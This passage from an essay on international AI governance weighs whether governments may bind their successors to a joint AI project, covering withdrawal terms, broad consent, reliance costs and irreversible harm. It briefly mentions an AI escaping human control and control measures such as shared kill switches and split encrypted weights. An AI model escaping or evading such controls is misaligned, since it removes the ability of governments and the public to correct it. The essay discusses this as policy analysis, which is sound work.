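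The two American exits from the Paris Agreement showed that a minimum term restrains the next president most when an outgoing president signs it. That is also when the term is hardest to defend, and joint projects have the same problem.

Posner and Vermeule reply that a reckless majority can already do terrible things, such as giving away the treasury or abolishing the armed forces. This is true, but it doesn't justify giving such a majority another way to do damage. They also expect legislatures to tie their successors' hands only when there is a strong consensus, partly because the same politicians may soon be the ones bound. That restraint is weak for a government sure it is about to lose power. An AI agreement could therefore let a new government cancel anything the previous one signed in its final months, as long as the new government repaid what the partners had already spent.

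Binding a rival is sometimes easier to justify. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik studied the human rights agreements of the late 1940s. Levinson and Sachs summarise his finding that newly established democracies tended to support binding obligations, while dictatorships and long-established democracies tended to reject them. The new democracies wanted protection against opponents who might abolish democracy. Restraining those opponents also protected elections that the opponents could win.

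The protection had limits. Army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, although the country had ratified the European Convention on Human Rights. Other members brought a case against the new regime, and in 1969 Greece withdrew from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention. It returned in 1974, after the dictatorship fell.

*Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), by Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Moravcsik, argues more broadly that international bodies can strengthen democracy at home by resisting special interests, protecting minorities and improving public debate. Erik Gartzke and Megumi Naoi objected in a 2011 reply that special interests can influence international bodies too. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik responded that democracy involves more than letting the current majority have its way.

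A joint AI project might not provide these benefits. If it worked under military security, it would do little for public debate, and its main contractor would be a powerful special interest. Both problems would be smaller in a civilian project that published its safety research and let outsiders examine its models.

### Four tests of a fair commitment

It is more legitimate to bind later governments to a commitment if most of the parties that might form those governments supported it. Levinson and Sachs describe a similar defence of constitutions, that it is fair to require unusually broad support to change them because adopting them required it too. The Iran nuclear deal would fail this test because majorities in both houses of Congress opposed it. The UN climate convention would pass, but senators agreed on it in 1992 partly because it required so little. An AI project should therefore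 need broad support for its payments and exit terms, not just for the general idea of cooperating.

Demanding broad consent also has a drawback. If the parties can't agree, private companies will keep deciding how to develop the most powerful AI, which no large majority voted for either.

Broad consent can exist without real debate. Both of Australia's main parties backed AUKUS, for example, but the opposition had less than a day to consider it. Levinson and Sachs suggest that voters and interest groups have a better chance of resisting entrenchment when it is visible. A government could keep an AI project's technical plans secret and still publish its costs, voting rules and exit charge before joining.

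Members should also have a realistic way to leave. A party that wins an election by promising to leave should be able to do so before the next election. ITER's ten-year ban on withdrawal would fail this test, and so would the 1962 Concorde treaty, which had no exit clause. A project could keep a long minimum term and still pass if members could leave early by paying a reasonable charge.

What counts as reasonable depends on how much others have lost by relying on the promise. In an earlier example, a country paid 10 for a share worth 15 if the project succeeded and 3 if an essential partner left. If the partner leaves, the country is 7 worse off than if it had never joined, and 12 worse off than if the partner had stayed. It has a strong claim to the 7, because the partner encouraged it to spend the money. Its claim to the other 5 is weaker, because that was a profit it hoped to make and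 it knew its partner held elections.

Jefferson would have rejected even the claim to 7. He wanted lenders to know in advance that a debt would lapse, so they would be on their guard. If nobody relied on long promises, nobody would be hurt when they lapsed. But countries would then struggle to build anything together that took longer than one electoral term. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert 2019) describes the same tension: stable law helps people plan but frustrates democratic majorities.

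A government could also abuse the reliance test by urging its partners to spend heavily just before an election it expected to lose. The partners' losses would still be real, but they would have less reason to complain if they had known that the opposition was against the project.

### Does irreversible harm justify stronger ties?

Voters can normally correct a mistake at the next election, which is a good reason to leave later majorities free, but that reason doesn't apply if the mistake is permanent. Levinson and Sachs discuss the law professor Richard Lazarus, who argues that lawmakers may legitimately make climate policy hard to weaken, because short-term interests could otherwise cause catastrophic damage. He still rejects an unrepealable climate law, partly because he considers a complete ban on changing it too extreme.

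A similar argument applies to AI. Forethought expects AI systems may eventually improve one another very rapidly, and thinks being able to pause then for even a few months could be hugely valuable. If a new government left the project at that point and restarted the race, later voters might have no chance to repair the damage. On this view, members should be least free to leave during the most dangerous period, even if they are fairly free to do so before and after it.

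The best objection is that any government can claim that the stakes are too high to leave to the voters. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a government that bound its successors might be wrong. The project itself could cause irreversible harm. Forethought wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and accepts that this would speed up AI development. People who think nobody should build AGI could win an election and still have to pay for the project.

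The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a better argument for binding countries to limits on AI than for binding them to help build it. Limits can also do permanent harm, since people might die of diseases that more advanced AI could have cured. But a later majority can lift a limit and build the AI, whereas it may be unable to get rid of an AI that has already escaped human control.

### What if the project itself becomes too powerful?

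Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of an international project compared with regulated private companies. It wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, and it wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions "where possible". Avoiding lock-in comes last in a list of aims ranked roughly from most to least important. The draft treaty fits this aim poorly because it has no withdrawal article, so it might lock in one of the biggest decisions, whether to remain a member.

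If the project abused its power, members that were free to leave could withhold their money and scientists. The Netherlands could also stop supplying the machines that make advanced chips. Strong commitments would take away these threats, so the danger of concentrated power is a reason for weaker commitments.

However, leaving does not necessarily stop the abuse. If New Zealand left, it might lose its access to the kill switches and its part of the encrypted model weights, while the project continued without it. An American exit could be worse, because the United States, as the main host, might end up with the control that the project was supposed to prevent. The freedom to leave is a useful check when the project needs a member that could not run it alone. This supports stricter exit terms for the main host than for the other members, though the United States might refuse to join on those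 terms.

The new democracies Moravcsik studied bound their successors mainly to protect later voters' ability to choose, which suggests another way to reconcile the two concerns. Some of the rules Forethought proposes, such as a ban on making the AI loyal to any one country or person, have a similar purpose. A government has a better case for making this ban hard to change than for locking in a budget or a research plan, because the ban also stops the government that wrote it from keeping power permanently.

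Levinson and Sachs point out that constitutional structures tend to favour some policies over others, and giving nine governments access to kill switches would favour those that wanted to move slowly. But a party that wanted to move faster could still argue for changing the rules and win a later election, which might be impossible if its opponents controlled an AI loyal only to them.
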